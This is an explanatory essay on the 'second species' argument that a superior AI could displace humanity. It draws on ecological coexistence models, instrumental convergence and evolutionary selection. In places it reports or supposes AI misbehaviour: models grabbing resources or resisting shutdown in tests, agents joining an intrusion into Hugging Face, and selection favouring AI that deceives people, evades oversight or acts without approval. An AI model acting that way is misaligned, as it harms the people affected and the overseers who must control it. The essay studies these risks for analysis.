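# Competition between humanity and a superior intelligence: the case for displacement and the niches in which humans might survive

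## The argument that a superior intelligence would displace humanity

The displacement argument holds that an artificial intelligence (AI) much more intelligent than humans, if it needed the same energy, land and materials, could take them from people as people have taken them from other animals. It could do so without hostility, just as people who drain a marsh for farmland destroy the habitat of its frogs but usually have nothing against them.

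Two terms recur throughout. *Displacement* is the loss by humans of resources or position to a competitor. A *superior rival* is an intelligence, or a population of them, that outperforms humans at nearly every task and needs resources that humans also need. In numbered form the argument runs:

1. Humans control what happens to other species, and to the land those species live on, because humans are more intelligent.
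2. An intelligence that outperforms humans at nearly every task could arise, most likely as AI.
3. It would want energy, land and materials that humans use, which would make it a superior rival.
4. Humans could not stop it from taking them.
5. So humans would lose them.

The last step, from 4 to 5, is not automatic. A rival that wanted human resources and could take them might still take only some, pay for them, or need the people who live on them. Most proposals for human survival depend on 5 not following from 4.

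AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, an entry in a wiki of arguments about AI risk, lists three objections to a premise similar to Premise 1. The first is that elephants are far more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any clear sense. The second is that calculators are better at arithmetic than any human but have no power over us. The third is that human dominance may owe less to individual brains than to culture, meaning the ability to store knowledge and pass it on. The third objection seems the strongest, but it offers little reassurance because AI systems can also share what they learn. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that unlimited numbers of AIs could cooperate, with a collective intelligence far beyond that of any human collaboration.

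Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps:

| Evidence | What it can test |
|---|---|
| Ecological theory | Whether the weaker of two competitors for the same resources must lose them (the step from 3 and 4 to 5) |
| Evolutionary theory | Whether AI systems would come to compete for resources (3), and whether a need for humans would restrain them (the step to 5) |
| Economic theory | Whether humans could still live by working, owning or trading (the step to 5) |
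| Laboratory and simulation experiments | Whether real or simulated competitors behave as the theories predict (3 and the step to 5) |
| The record of displaced species and working animals | Whether intelligence explains human dominance (1), and how much the losers lost (5) |
| AI systems now in use | How close AI has come to outperforming people (2), and whether it already acquires resources or evades control (3 and 4) |
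| Expert forecasts | How probable informed people think a superior intelligence and a bad outcome are (2 and 5) |

### From Butler to the "second species"

The argument predates the computer. The English writer Samuel Butler made it in June 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, in a letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. The letter was entitled *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever, in which usefulness to people played the role that natural selection plays among plants and animals. People were giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and he expected this power to do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He wrote that in the course of ages "we shall find ourselves the inferior race".

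Butler expected the machines to keep humans much as humans keep horses and dogs, not to exterminate them. He thought humans would probably live better that way than in their "present wild state". The machines would need people to feed them, repair them, build their successors and break up the dead ones for parts, so he thought it reasonable to suppose that they would treat people kindly.

The letter gives grounds for doubting this. Butler's evidence was that humans are kind to their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep, and to make it fit he had to maintain that meat-eating has added more to the happiness of animals than it has taken away. Machines would also depend on humans only until they could reproduce without help, and he granted that people would work towards that themselves, since it was in their interest. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. It is hard to tell how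 seriously he meant any of it, but he kept the idea and reused the piece in his novel *Erewhon* (1872) as "The Book of the Machines" (Osborne, *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*).

Later writers mostly kept the idea of succession but no longer expected it to be kind. The computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He drew on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who held that biological species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors", a line repeated in IT Jungle's *As I See It* (2006). The AI researcher Stuart Russell called the issue the "gorilla problem". According to a passage quoted in the review *Human Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that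 became human. Russell asks whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy after building something more intelligent than themselves.

The argument's current name, the "second species" argument, comes from Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). It holds that humans control the world through abilities that let them coordinate and build technology, that AIs will eventually surpass them at those tasks, and that if the AIs do not want to obey, humanity will become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Unlike the list above, Ngo's full version also assumes that the AIs will be autonomous agents with large, long-term goals, and that those goals will by default conflict with what people want. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the shortest version. His one premise is that such AIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and his conclusion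 is "That's scary". He adds that this is very far from airtight.

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) examined Butler's hope using a mathematical model of human and AI populations that affect each other's growth. They found that dependence on humans can favour AI behaviour that benefits humans, but only under conditions that may not last.

### Why goals of many kinds give reason to acquire resources

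The usual defence of premise 3, which may look like the weakest, is that a machine can have reason to acquire resources even if nobody builds it to be greedy. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors. The robot therefore has reason to get both, and nothing in its goal gives it a reason not to break into computers or rob banks. The same reasoning applies to a machine that designs bridges or looks for new drugs. This is known as *instrumental convergence*, meaning that agents with very different final goals (the things they want for their own sake) have reason to pursue the same means.

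Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims about power-seeking. The weakest is that resources and other forms of power would help with a wide range of goals, which few people deny. A stronger claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue them. The strongest is that agents would pursue them to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds the leading arguments for it inadequate. He points out that agents have more than one goal. Money would help him with many things, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others.

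Thorstad also doubts that a highly capable AI would hold a goal as crude as the chess robot's. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect every living person with tumours for research in order to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A model's answer is weak evidence of how it would act. Tests of behaviour are better evidence, and their results are mixed. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) found that ten models took such shortcuts, including grabbing resources or resisting shutdown, in only 5.1 percent of 1,680 runs. But Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

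Tarsney (2025) gives a more formal answer in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He supposes that an observer knows nothing about an agent's final goals, except that the agent picks whichever option has the highest expected value according to those goals. Each option leaves the agent with a set of futures, or gambles over futures, that it could still bring about. More power means a larger set. If one option keeps open everything that another does and more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose it.

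Many real options cannot be ranked in this way, however. Take ten possible outcomes and two options, a case that follows Tarsney's proof:

- The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely.
- The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3 in 12, with 1 in 12 for each of the others.

An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect (value 1) and one worthless (value 0) should take the first option, which is worth 1 to it, over the second, which is worth 11/12. An agent that cares about only one outcome should take the second option if it is worth 1/4 to it and the first is worth 1/9. Without knowing something about the agent's goals, nobody can say which option it would prefer, or which gives it more "power" in a sense that predicts its choice.

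The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every goal favours seeking such power, unless the agent already expects to do very well without it or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. So if humans could not stop an AI from taking what it wanted (premise 4), it is more likely to want a great deal (premise 3). Tarsney thinks that in a world with many agents, where none could hope for so much power, we may learn little about how agents would behave from the fact that power is useful for most goals.

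An AI may also want only a limited amount of resources. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Gans models a "jungle economy", in which any agent can take everything held by a weaker one. If the strongest agent is an AI that always gains from having more, it ends up with all the resources. If it does best with less than the total, some remain for humans, though perhaps less than before. But an AI with a modest goal might still want a lot of resources. Omohundro also expects agents to protect themselves, with backup copies in many places and defences against intrusion, and there is no natural point at which a system is safe enough.

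Thorstad's objection is strongest against a scenario in which one agent knowingly accepts the ruin of humanity to gain power. Displacement can happen without such an agent. If many AI systems each took a little more land or electricity for ordinary purposes, together they could leave people without enough, even if none of them aimed to.

### Competition, attack and the grades of loss

In competition, a rival harms people by taking a resource they need. A data centre built on a wheat field deprives people of the wheat, even if its owner bears them no ill will. In a deliberate attack, the rival acts against the people themselves. An attack need not come from hatred either. Omohundro's chess robot would have reason to permanently stop a roboticist who kept trying to unplug it, because it could not win games while unplugged. Eliezer Yudkowsky's much-repeated line, quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic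 AI drives*, describes a case somewhere between competition and attack: the AI neither loves nor hates you, "but you are made of atoms it can use for something else".

Moving to land that a superior intelligence had no use for would let people escape competition with it, but would not protect them from attack if it still regarded them as a threat.

Some kinds of power do not set agents against each other. Tarsney imagines friends so deferential that any one of them could choose the pizza toppings for the whole group, which means they all have complete power over the choice at once. But when agents want different things and will not give way, one agent's power comes at least partly at the expense of another's, as is usually the case with land and energy.

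Displacement comes in three grades, and the argument in its bare form leaves open which one humans would suffer:

- *Loss of control.* Humans live on, perhaps in comfort, but no longer decide what happens to them. Butler's humans, in the position of horses and dogs, are an example, and Hendrycks has something similar in mind in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) when he warns that people could become "a displaced, second-class species".
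- *Reduction to a remnant.* A small population survives on what the competitor has left or set aside. Wild gorillas live this way, in patches of African forest whose size depends largely on human decisions.
- *Extinction.* Nobody survives. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of domestic cattle, died out in the seventeenth century after centuries of hunting and the spread of farms and livestock over its range.

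AI Impacts states a stronger conclusion, that the future would lose most of its value. This requires a separate premise about what makes a future valuable, which someone could reject while accepting all five steps above.

### Niches and five proposed ways to survive

Ecologists describe this kind of competition in terms of niches. A population's *niche* is the set of resources and conditions on which it lives, including its role among other populations. *Niche overlap* is the degree to which two populations use the same limited resources. If the overlap is large enough, one population may eliminate the other by making more effective use of the resource that limits them both, which is called *competitive exclusion*. The equations that describe it give exact conditions for the weaker competitor's survival.

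Butler unintentionally gave an example of partial overlap. He thought that watches might one day replace clocks, and that clocks would then go extinct "like the earlier saurians". More than 160 years later, there are still clocks on towers and kitchen walls, where a watch is not much use. The needs of humans and AI would also partly overlap. Computers don't need food or oxygen, but both computers and people use electricity, land, metals and often fresh water.

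Writers on the subject have proposed five main ways for humans to survive alongside a superior rival:

1. Separate resources: humans live on things that the rival does not want, or on what is left once it has enough.
2. Mutual dependence: the rival needs humans in order to persist, as Butler supposed, or needs living things in general, as James Lovelock suggests in Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, where machines rely on organic life to keep the Earth cool.
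3. Work: humans carry out tasks that the rival assigns to them, in return for the means to live.
4. Ownership or trade: humans own part of what the rival produces or have something to sell to it, and Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even an acquisitive superintelligence might gain more from taxing people or trading with them than from taking everything.
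5. Being kept: the rival maintains humans for reasons of its own, perhaps as people keep gardens, since Penguin Random House's description of *Novacene*, Lovelock's book on the subject, has such beings regard humans as humans now regard plants.

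## What ecological theory says about competitors for the same resources

Premises 3 and 4 of the displacement argument give humans a rival that wants their resources and can take them. Ecologists have studied for about a century whether the weaker competitor must then lose. Their usual starting point is a pair of equations by the mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. With H for humans and A for AI, and in the form used by Badali and Zilman (2020), in *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion*, the equations are:

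```
dH/dt = r_H × H × [1 − (H + a × A) / K_H]
dA/dt = r_A × A × [1 − (A + b × H) / K_A]
```

- H is the number of humans and A the number of AI units. A unit can be anything countable, such as a rack of servers with its power supply.
- dH/dt and dA/dt are the speeds at which the two numbers change.
- r_H and r_A are the growth rates per head when there is plenty of everything.
- K_H and K_A are the *carrying capacities*. A carrying capacity is the population size that an environment can sustain when no competitor is present.
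- a is the effect of one AI unit on humans, compared with the effect of one more human. If a is 0.4, ten AI units use up as much of what people live on as four people would.
- b is the effect of one human on AI, compared in the same way with one more AI unit.

The coefficients a and b measure niche overlap. When a = 0, AI takes nothing that people need, and when a = 1, each AI unit competes with people as strongly as another person does. The term in square brackets in the first equation is the fraction of their maximum growth rate that humans can still achieve. It falls to zero when H + a × A reaches K_H, and above that the human population shrinks.

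### When humans could recover from rarity

To find out whether two competitors can coexist, ecologists imagine one of them reduced to a handful while the other is at full size, and ask whether the handful would increase. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* calls the growth rate of the rare population its invasion growth rate. If it is positive, the population can climb away from extinction, at least in the short term. If it is negative, the population dwindles to nothing. For humans the calculation takes four steps:

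1. With almost no humans around, AI settles at its carrying capacity, so A = K_A.
2. H is now so small that it can be ignored inside the bracket, which becomes 1 − a × K_A / K_H.
3. Growth per human is therefore r_H × (1 − a × K_A / K_H).
4. This is positive only if a is smaller than K_H / K_A.

Suppose the world could support 10 billion people without AI, or 20 billion AI units without people. In billions, K_H = 10 and K_A = 20, so humans can persist if a stays below K_H/K_A = 0.5. A value of 0.4 meets that condition. If technology then raises K_A to 1,000, the limit drops to 0.01, and 0.4 is forty times the limit. A fixed partial overlap therefore does not protect humans against a rival whose capacity keeps growing.

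But the effect on people depends on how AI's capacity grows. The product a × K_A is the total burden that a full-sized AI population puts on people, and humans can recover if it is less than K_H. If engineers halve the electricity and other resources each AI unit needs, K_A doubles but a halves, so the burden stays the same. If AI expands onto resources that people don't use, the burden doesn't rise either. Growth threatens people when AI takes more of what they live on, for example because solar panels become so cheap that it pays to cover wheat fields with them.

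Humans can pass the test and still do badly. With a and b both at 0.4 and K_A at 20, the equations settle at about 2.4 billion people and 19 billion AI units. Humans survive, but at less than a quarter of the population the world could support without AI.

The growth rates r_H and r_A do not appear in the condition, so how quickly AI copies itself affects when it reaches its capacity but not which population persists. The size of the burden does affect how fast humans decline. The decline could be too slow for anyone to notice in a lifetime, or as fast as in a famine. Suppose the human population could grow by at most 2 percent a year and the AI population is already at its capacity. If a is 0.6 and K_A is 20, the last humans halve in number about every 170 years. If a is 0.4 and K_A is 1,000, they halve in less than a year.

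A population that could not recover from a few individuals may still resist displacement when it is large, as the human population is today. Cui, Marsland and Mehta (2024), in *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*, point out that the test can miss such cases. In the equations above, an established human population can keep a few AI units from spreading if b is greater than K_A / K_H. This threshold rises with K_A, so a head start protects humans less as AI's capacity grows. The threshold is 2 when K_A is 20, but 100 when K_A is 1,000. In the second case, each person would have to use up more of what AI needs than a hundred AI units do.

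Badali and Zilman added random births and deaths to the equations and found that chance eventually ends even stable coexistence. But unless the competitors' niches overlap completely, the average time before this happens grows exponentially with the size of the populations, so the risk would be small for billions of people but might be large for a few hundred. A small group trying to re-establish itself can also die out by chance, even if its expected growth is positive. In their model, the group's chance of success falls steadily as overlap increases.

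### Tilman's rule and Chesson's conditions

The Lotka-Volterra equations do not specify what the two populations are competing for. The American ecologist David Tilman used models that track the resource itself. His best-known result is that when several populations depend on one limiting resource, the one that can survive on the lowest level of it wins. Ecologists write this level as R* ("R star").

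Suppose that people and AI draw on the same lake. To keep their numbers steady, people need the lake to be at least 5 metres deep, while AI needs only 3 metres. While the lake is deeper than 5 metres, both populations grow and the water falls. At 5 metres people stop increasing, but AI keeps growing and drawing water until the lake is 3 metres deep, and by then people are dying out.

Under this rule, intelligence and fast growth matter only to the extent that they help a competitor live on less. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single chip in an AI data centre can use several hundred. This might favour humans, but a whole human also needs food, warmth and space. The rule also assumes that the supply is open to everyone and that competitors harm each other only by using it up. A rival that could fence off a lake could displace people without being able to live on less water than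 they do.

The weaker competitor has a better chance of surviving when there is more than one resource. In models of this kind, as Cui and colleagues explain, the number of populations that can stably coexist is at most the number of resources. Tilman found that two competitors can coexist on two resources only if each is the better survivor on one of them, the supply is not too lopsided, and each uses up relatively more of the resource that limits its own growth. AI might not meet the third requirement. If electricity limits AI and farmland limits people, they can coexist as long as AI mostly uses up electricity. But if AI generates that electricity by covering farmland with solar panels, it uses up the resource that limits people.

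Some resources cannot replace each other. A plant needs carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus, and it dies if any one is too scarce, however abundant the others are. People likewise need both water and food. Living on separate resources therefore has to work for every essential resource. Humans could keep all their farmland and still die out for lack of water, a possibility that is easy to miss in a single average figure like a.

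In the most widely used account of coexistence, by the ecologist Peter Chesson, each competitor must limit itself more than it limits the other. In the equations above, one more unit of AI lowers AI's growth by 1/K_A of its maximum rate and human growth by a/K_H of its maximum rate. Chesson's rule requires the first fraction to be larger, which is equivalent to the condition for human recovery. With K_H = 10, K_A = 20 and a = 0.4, the fractions are 0.05 and 0.04, so humans persist. With K_A at 1,000, they are 0.001 and 0.04, so the condition fails, because each added unit of AI barely slows AI's own growth but slows human growth as much as before.

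Chesson also separated two things that decide the outcome. One is niche overlap, written ρ, which here is the square root of a × b. The other is the *fitness ratio*, a measure of how much stronger one competitor is overall, which here is (K_A / K_H) times the square root of a/b. The two populations coexist if

```
ρ < fitness ratio < 1/ρ
```

If a and b are both 0.4, then ρ is 0.4 and the fitness ratio is K_A / K_H, which must lie between 0.4 and 2.5 for the two to coexist. A ratio of 2 is within that range, but a ratio of 100 is far outside it. There are two ways to help the weaker side. Slower AI development or brain implants for people would narrow the gap in strength, and living on different resources would reduce the overlap. Cui and colleagues show that narrowing the gap is never enough without some difference in niche. The gap with a superior rival is presumably wide, so coexistence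 depends almost entirely on keeping the overlap small.

None of these numbers should be taken as an estimate. *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (2022) argues that Chesson's separation works only in models much like Lotka and Volterra's, and that "fitness ratio" is a misleading name for what seems to remain after isolating ρ. Cui and colleagues add that when a resource arrives from outside at a fixed rate, as sunlight does, the effect of one population on another depends on which populations are already there. The recovery test is better justified because it checks only whether a rare population would grow, and that question makes sense whatever the right equations are.

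### The paradox of the plankton

Phytoplankton seem to break the rule of competitive exclusion. Dozens of species of these microscopic algae live together near the sea's surface on light and a few dissolved nutrients. In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson called this the paradox of the plankton, and suggested that the water changes too often for any one species to eliminate the others. Biologists have since proposed other explanations. Viruses may spread fastest in the most numerous species and so keep it from taking over. Populations may also keep rising and falling in cycles, which Badali and Zilman note can let more species persist than there are limiting factors.

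Exclusion can be slow and easily interrupted, so a turbulent world with many competing AIs might have room for people too. But changing conditions help a weak competitor only if they sometimes favour it, and few events seem likely to put humans ahead of an intelligence that is better at nearly everything. A solar storm that destroyed most electronics might, but an AI that saw it coming could shield its machines.

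The virus explanation has a similar weakness. Malicious software that struck the most common AI would reduce its numbers, but the electricity and land it had been using might well go to the second most common AI rather than to people. Cycles would also offer people little protection, because a population is small at the bottom of each cycle and a run of bad luck can wipe it out. The plankton show that exclusion is far from automatic, but what protects them might not protect people.

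### What humans and AI both need

Could humans keep the overlap small by living on different things? The two would have at least five needs in common:

| Need | Humans | AI | Where the needs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Food, fuel and electricity | Electricity | AI does not eat, and could collect sunlight in space |
| Land | Fertile soil, places to live | Sites for power plants, solar panels and data centres | Deserts suit solar panels and grow little food |
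| Water | Fresh water for drinking and crops | Often fresh water, for cooling | Machines could use seawater or other ways of cooling |
| Minerals | Metals for tools and machines, phosphate for fertiliser | Silicon, copper, aluminium and many rarer elements | People can live with few metals, though not in their present numbers |
| A tolerable temperature | A narrow range, for crops as well as bodies | Chips that do not overheat | Machines could work in places too cold or airless for people |

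A separate carrying capacity for each population is most misleading when the populations compete for land. *Models of Ecological Fitting* (2026) points out that the standard equations suit some pairs of species better than others. Trees compete for the same space and light, so a shared capacity may describe them better, with each additional tree leaving less room for the rest. The capacity for birds, by contrast, depends on how many trees there are. Humans and AI on flat, sunny ground would be more like two kinds of tree. But if AI needed living things the way birds need trees, destroying those living things would lower its own capacity, which is roughly what Lovelock proposes.

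### Bardi: AI leaves for space

*The Limits to AIs*, an essay the Italian chemist Ugo Bardi wrote with the AI model Claude, makes the fullest case for separation by place. Bardi starts from competitive exclusion, which the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause demonstrated with single-celled animals in 1934. He reasons that AI would run on solar power and its panels would compete for the land people need to grow food, so humans risk being "paneled out". In the extreme case, panels cover the whole Earth and nothing biological survives.

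Bardi thinks something like a treeline could prevent humans from being displaced. Trees usually beat grass to the light, but grass can live higher on a mountain than trees can. The best places for solar panels are deserts such as the Sahara and the Atacama, where few people have ever lived. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 percent of ice-free land is poor for solar power but decent for humans. This includes rainforests, where clouds cut the sunlight by 40 to 60 percent, and most land above about 60 degrees of latitude.

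Stronger sunlight would draw AI away from most of Earth and into space. A solar panel orbiting the Sun at Earth's distance receives a constant 1,360 watts per square metre, while the best sites on the ground average about 200. Bardi expects AI to end up mostly in a ring of satellites, keeping some mining and solar power near the equator, while humans live in the temperate and polar regions.

Expanding into a better place does not mean leaving the old one. A company that opens a rich new mine keeps the old one running as long as it is profitable. Trees cannot grow above the treeline, but solar panels still work in a cloudy valley, though less well, and Bardi accepts that AI could put panels there. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, yet *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues that a superintelligence would not give up even that.

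AI in orbit could also burden people on the ground. In the earlier example, K_A rises from 20 to 1,000. If all 980 additional units are in space and need nothing from Earth, the burden on humans stays at 20 × 0.4 = 8, which is below 10, so humans persist. But if each unit in orbit needs minerals or launch sites, and this burdens people just 0.01 times as much as another person would, the 980 units add 9.8. The total is then 17.8, and humans could not recover.

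Bardi expects AI to keep needing minerals. He suggests the Moon, Mars and the asteroids as sources, but thinks some elements, perhaps copper, might still come from Earth. The humans in his future are "mined out". They are fewer, have simpler technology, and recycle the ruins of the old civilisation. Unlike farmland, a rich ore deposit does not come back when the competitor leaves. Even if Bardi is right about the treeline, humans would be a remnant, although perhaps a large and contented one.

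The order of events may be the most serious problem. The first panels, chips and rockets have to come from Earth, and making them will compete with people's needs for energy and materials before any relief arrives from space. Prospect's *Why tech billionaires dream of servers in the sky* lists the obstacles: the cost of launching so much weight, the shielding that chips need against radiation, and the large radiators needed to shed heat without air. A sufficiently intelligent AI could probably solve all of these. *AI and Planet Earth Are Incompatible* predicts that AI will start on the Moon before it mines anything on Earth, because low gravity and the absence of weather and water would make mining and building much cheaper there. But the AI would still have to get its first machines to the Moon. Bardi calls the competition for land a transient situation, but a few decades of it might be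 enough to do the damage.

### Lovelock: machines need a living planet

James Lovelock, the British scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis, offers a reason for machines to keep the Earth habitable. In the best-known form of the hypothesis, living things and their surroundings make up a single system that keeps the planet fit for life. According to Lovelock, the Sun has grown about 20 percent brighter in 3.5 billion years, which should have heated the Earth's surface to 50 °C and set off a runaway greenhouse effect. He credits life with preventing this.

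*Our Cyborg Progeny*, in the London Review of Books, describes Daisyworld, a computer model that Lovelock and Andrew Watson built in 1983 to show how living things could regulate a planet's temperature. Black daisies absorb heat, so they do well while the planet is cool, and they warm it. As it gets hotter, white daisies do better, and they cool it by reflecting sunlight. Together the daisies keep the temperature within bounds without intending to.

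In *Novacene* (2019), Lovelock applied this to intelligent machines, which he called cyborgs although they would contain no flesh. Powell (2019) reports in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* that, like people, they could not tolerate more than about 50 °C. So they would want a cool planet, and Lovelock wrote in Nautilus that they would need "us and the whole organic world" to keep it cool, "initially at least".

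Lovelock suggested that the machines might cover large areas with mirrors to reflect the Sun's heat, a method that does not require forests. Since machines would not need oxygen or water, they might later replace plants with silicon equivalents that generate electricity. "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die", he wrote, and he did not expect the machines to grieve for humans. A reviewer in UnHerd goes further and asks what would stop such powerful AIs from removing the warm atmosphere or turning the whole Earth into memory banks and processors.

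It is also doubtful that humans and machines share an interest in a mild climate, because machines could keep themselves cool without keeping the whole planet cool. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions a future in which AI boils the oceans as coolant, which would keep its machines at a workable temperature but kill everything in the sea.

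Lovelock's argument offers some hope for plants, at least for a while, but much less for humans, because even if the machines did need living things, they might not need people. Forests and algae do the cooling that Lovelock describes, whereas humans are heating the planet. The London Review of Books makes this objection and raises the possibility that the machines would keep humans around out of nostalgia. A machine that wanted to protect the rainforests might begin by removing the farmers at their edges.

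The Sun is also brightening very slowly. In the interview *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future* (Powell, 2019), Lovelock said that his machines would think at least 10,000 times faster than people and might not worry about a danger that seemed to them unbelievably distant. Human-caused global warming is a nearer threat, but he expected the machines to deal with it by engineering.

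### What the equations leave out

The populations in the equations respond only to current numbers, whereas people and AI can both act on forecasts. People could see K_A rising and hold it down by capping the land or electricity that AI may use while there was still little AI. But AI could also plan ahead and claim land decades before needing it, and people would then lose that land earlier than the equations predict.

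The equations also assume that AI multiplies until it runs out of something it needs or competition stops it. A real AI population might stop sooner because its goals were modest or because it cared about people. Whether humans could recover from rarity would then depend on the AI population's actual size, not the size it could reach. With K_H = 10 and a = 0.4, they could recover as long as there were fewer than 25 billion AI units, even if there was room for 1,000 billion. The equations also leave out AI that actively helps or attacks people, which Lo and Zhao's model of the two populations includes.

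Finally, a, b and the two capacities are constants in the model, but a superior rival could change them. Living things do this without meaning to. Around two billion years ago, photosynthesising bacteria filled the air with oxygen, which Cui and colleagues give as the most dramatic example of organisms transforming their environment. AI could do this deliberately and much faster. It might switch its cooling to seawater and leave the rivers to people, which would lower a. Or it might start using something it had always left alone, for example by burning forests for fuel. Humans can change their own niche too, by growing food in greenhouses or in tanks of microbes, but presumably not as quickly as a superior rival could move into it. An arrangement that separates the two today may therefore no longer do so in fifty years.

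Restraint is harder to rely on if there is more than one *AI lineage*, meaning a group of AI systems that share inherited traits, such as a model family and its successors. If one lineage leaves half the farmland to people, another could still take it.

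## Would AI systems evolve into competitors?

An AI lineage that took the farmland other lineages left to people would have more resources for growth, and in time it might become the most common. AI could therefore become acquisitive without anyone designing it to be. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks based *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* on this idea, which supports premise 3 (that AI would want what humans use) independently of instrumental convergence. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), the Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry finds it strange that people who worry about AI pay so little attention to evolution. Natural selection has a long record of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, he writes, whereas instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. Boudry nevertheless thinks Hendrycks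 is wrong about current AI.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks starts from three conditions for natural selection, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out and which make no mention of genes. He then adds two claims about what will happen once AI meets them:

1. *Variation.* AI systems differ from one another. A bank and an army will adapt the same model in different ways.
2. *Retention.* New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse code, designs and training data, or because one system learns by imitating another.
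3. *Differential fitness.* Some systems leave more successors than others. Web browsers did the same: users deserted Internet Explorer for Chrome, and Microsoft built its next browser on the technology behind Chrome.
4. *Less oversight.* Firms and states compete, and those that let AI act without checking everything are faster and cheaper. After a year in which the checkers have found nothing to correct, their salaries look like a waste of money.
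5. *Selfish traits.* With people watching less closely, the systems that spread most are those that are good at spreading, including by deceiving people, gathering resources or making themselves hard to switch off.

In the technical sense used here, a system is "selfish" if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends anything. Suppose a hospital runs two AI systems, and its pharmacy and payroll depend so heavily on one of them that switching it off would close the building for a week. When money is short, the hospital will switch off the other one, and the first will survive without having wanted to.

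Weak rules can help a system in the same way. An AI ordered never to break the law has fewer options than one ordered not to get caught. The second may rarely use its extra options, but it has an advantage whenever breaking the law would help.

Hendrycks defines selfishness so broadly that an AI counts as selfish if it takes over a task and leaves a person jobless. A tractor that replaced farm workers would also meet this definition. So even if selfish AI in this sense is bound to spread, it may not be greedy or hostile.

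Selection can also produce helpfulness, but Hendrycks doubts that any of the usual mechanisms would protect people. Animals do favours for those who can return them, but a far more capable AI might get as little from us as we get from ravens. Animals also help their relatives, but humans are more closely related to cows than to any AI. Groups whose members help each other can outcompete groups whose members don't, but a group of AIs might do better without humans, just as a jury of adults wouldn't improve by adding toddlers. The point about favours depends on whether AI could manage without people, a question Lo and Zhao address with a model.

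Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already weakens oversight. Engineers could read the rules that Deep Blue followed when it beat the world chess champion in 1997, but they cannot read a modern neural network that way. Developers gave up understanding for performance, but they also got a much more useful product, since Deep Blue could only play chess. It is therefore hard to tell how much understanding they would have given up just to keep up with a rival.

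### The Price equation and a 10 percent advantage

The mathematics behind the argument is the Price equation, which gives the change in the average value of any trait from one generation to the next. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in a form that comes to this:

```
change in z̄ = Cov(f / f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z)
```

- z is the trait in one system. Here z = 1 if the system acts without waiting for human approval, and z = 0 if it waits.
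- z̄ is the average of z, which in this case is the share of systems that don't wait.
- f is the number of copies or successors that a system leaves, and f̄ is the average of f.
- Cov is the covariance. It is positive if systems with the trait leave more successors than systems without it.
- z′ is the average value of the trait among a system's successors. The second average counts each system in proportion to how many successors it leaves.

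The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of changes between parent and offspring, such as mutation or retraining.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 AI systems act without approval and the rest wait for it. Each system that waits leaves one successor, while each that doesn't leaves 1.1 on average, because customers like the speed. The next generation has 990 systems that wait and 11 that don't, so the share that doesn't wait rises only from 1 percent to about 1.1 percent. But the ratio of systems that don't wait to those that do grows by a tenth every generation, so after 50 generations it is about 117 times as large. The systems that don't wait are then 54 percent of the total, and after 100 generations they are more than 99 percent.

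If a generation is a yearly product release, 50 generations take half a century, during which laws and customers will change many times, but if agents copy themselves every day, they take about seven weeks. The calculation also assumes that the advantage lasts, but a few expensive accidents could end it.

People can use the second term to counter the trait's spread. Suppose engineers find and retrain 10 percent of the systems that don't wait in each generation. The 11 successors then become 9.9, fewer than the original 10, and the trait dies out. The break-even point is one in eleven, or about 9 percent. If engineers catch only 5 percent, the trait spreads until 45 percent of systems have it and stays at that level. If acting without approval doubled a system's successors, engineers would have to catch half to stop the trait from spreading.

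People can also change the first term. If customers disliked unapproved actions enough that systems taking them had 10 percent fewer successors, the same arithmetic would make the trait rarer. The equation applies both to wolves, which evolved in the wild, and to poodles, which people bred, so it can't be used to predict which of them AI will resemble.

### Domestication

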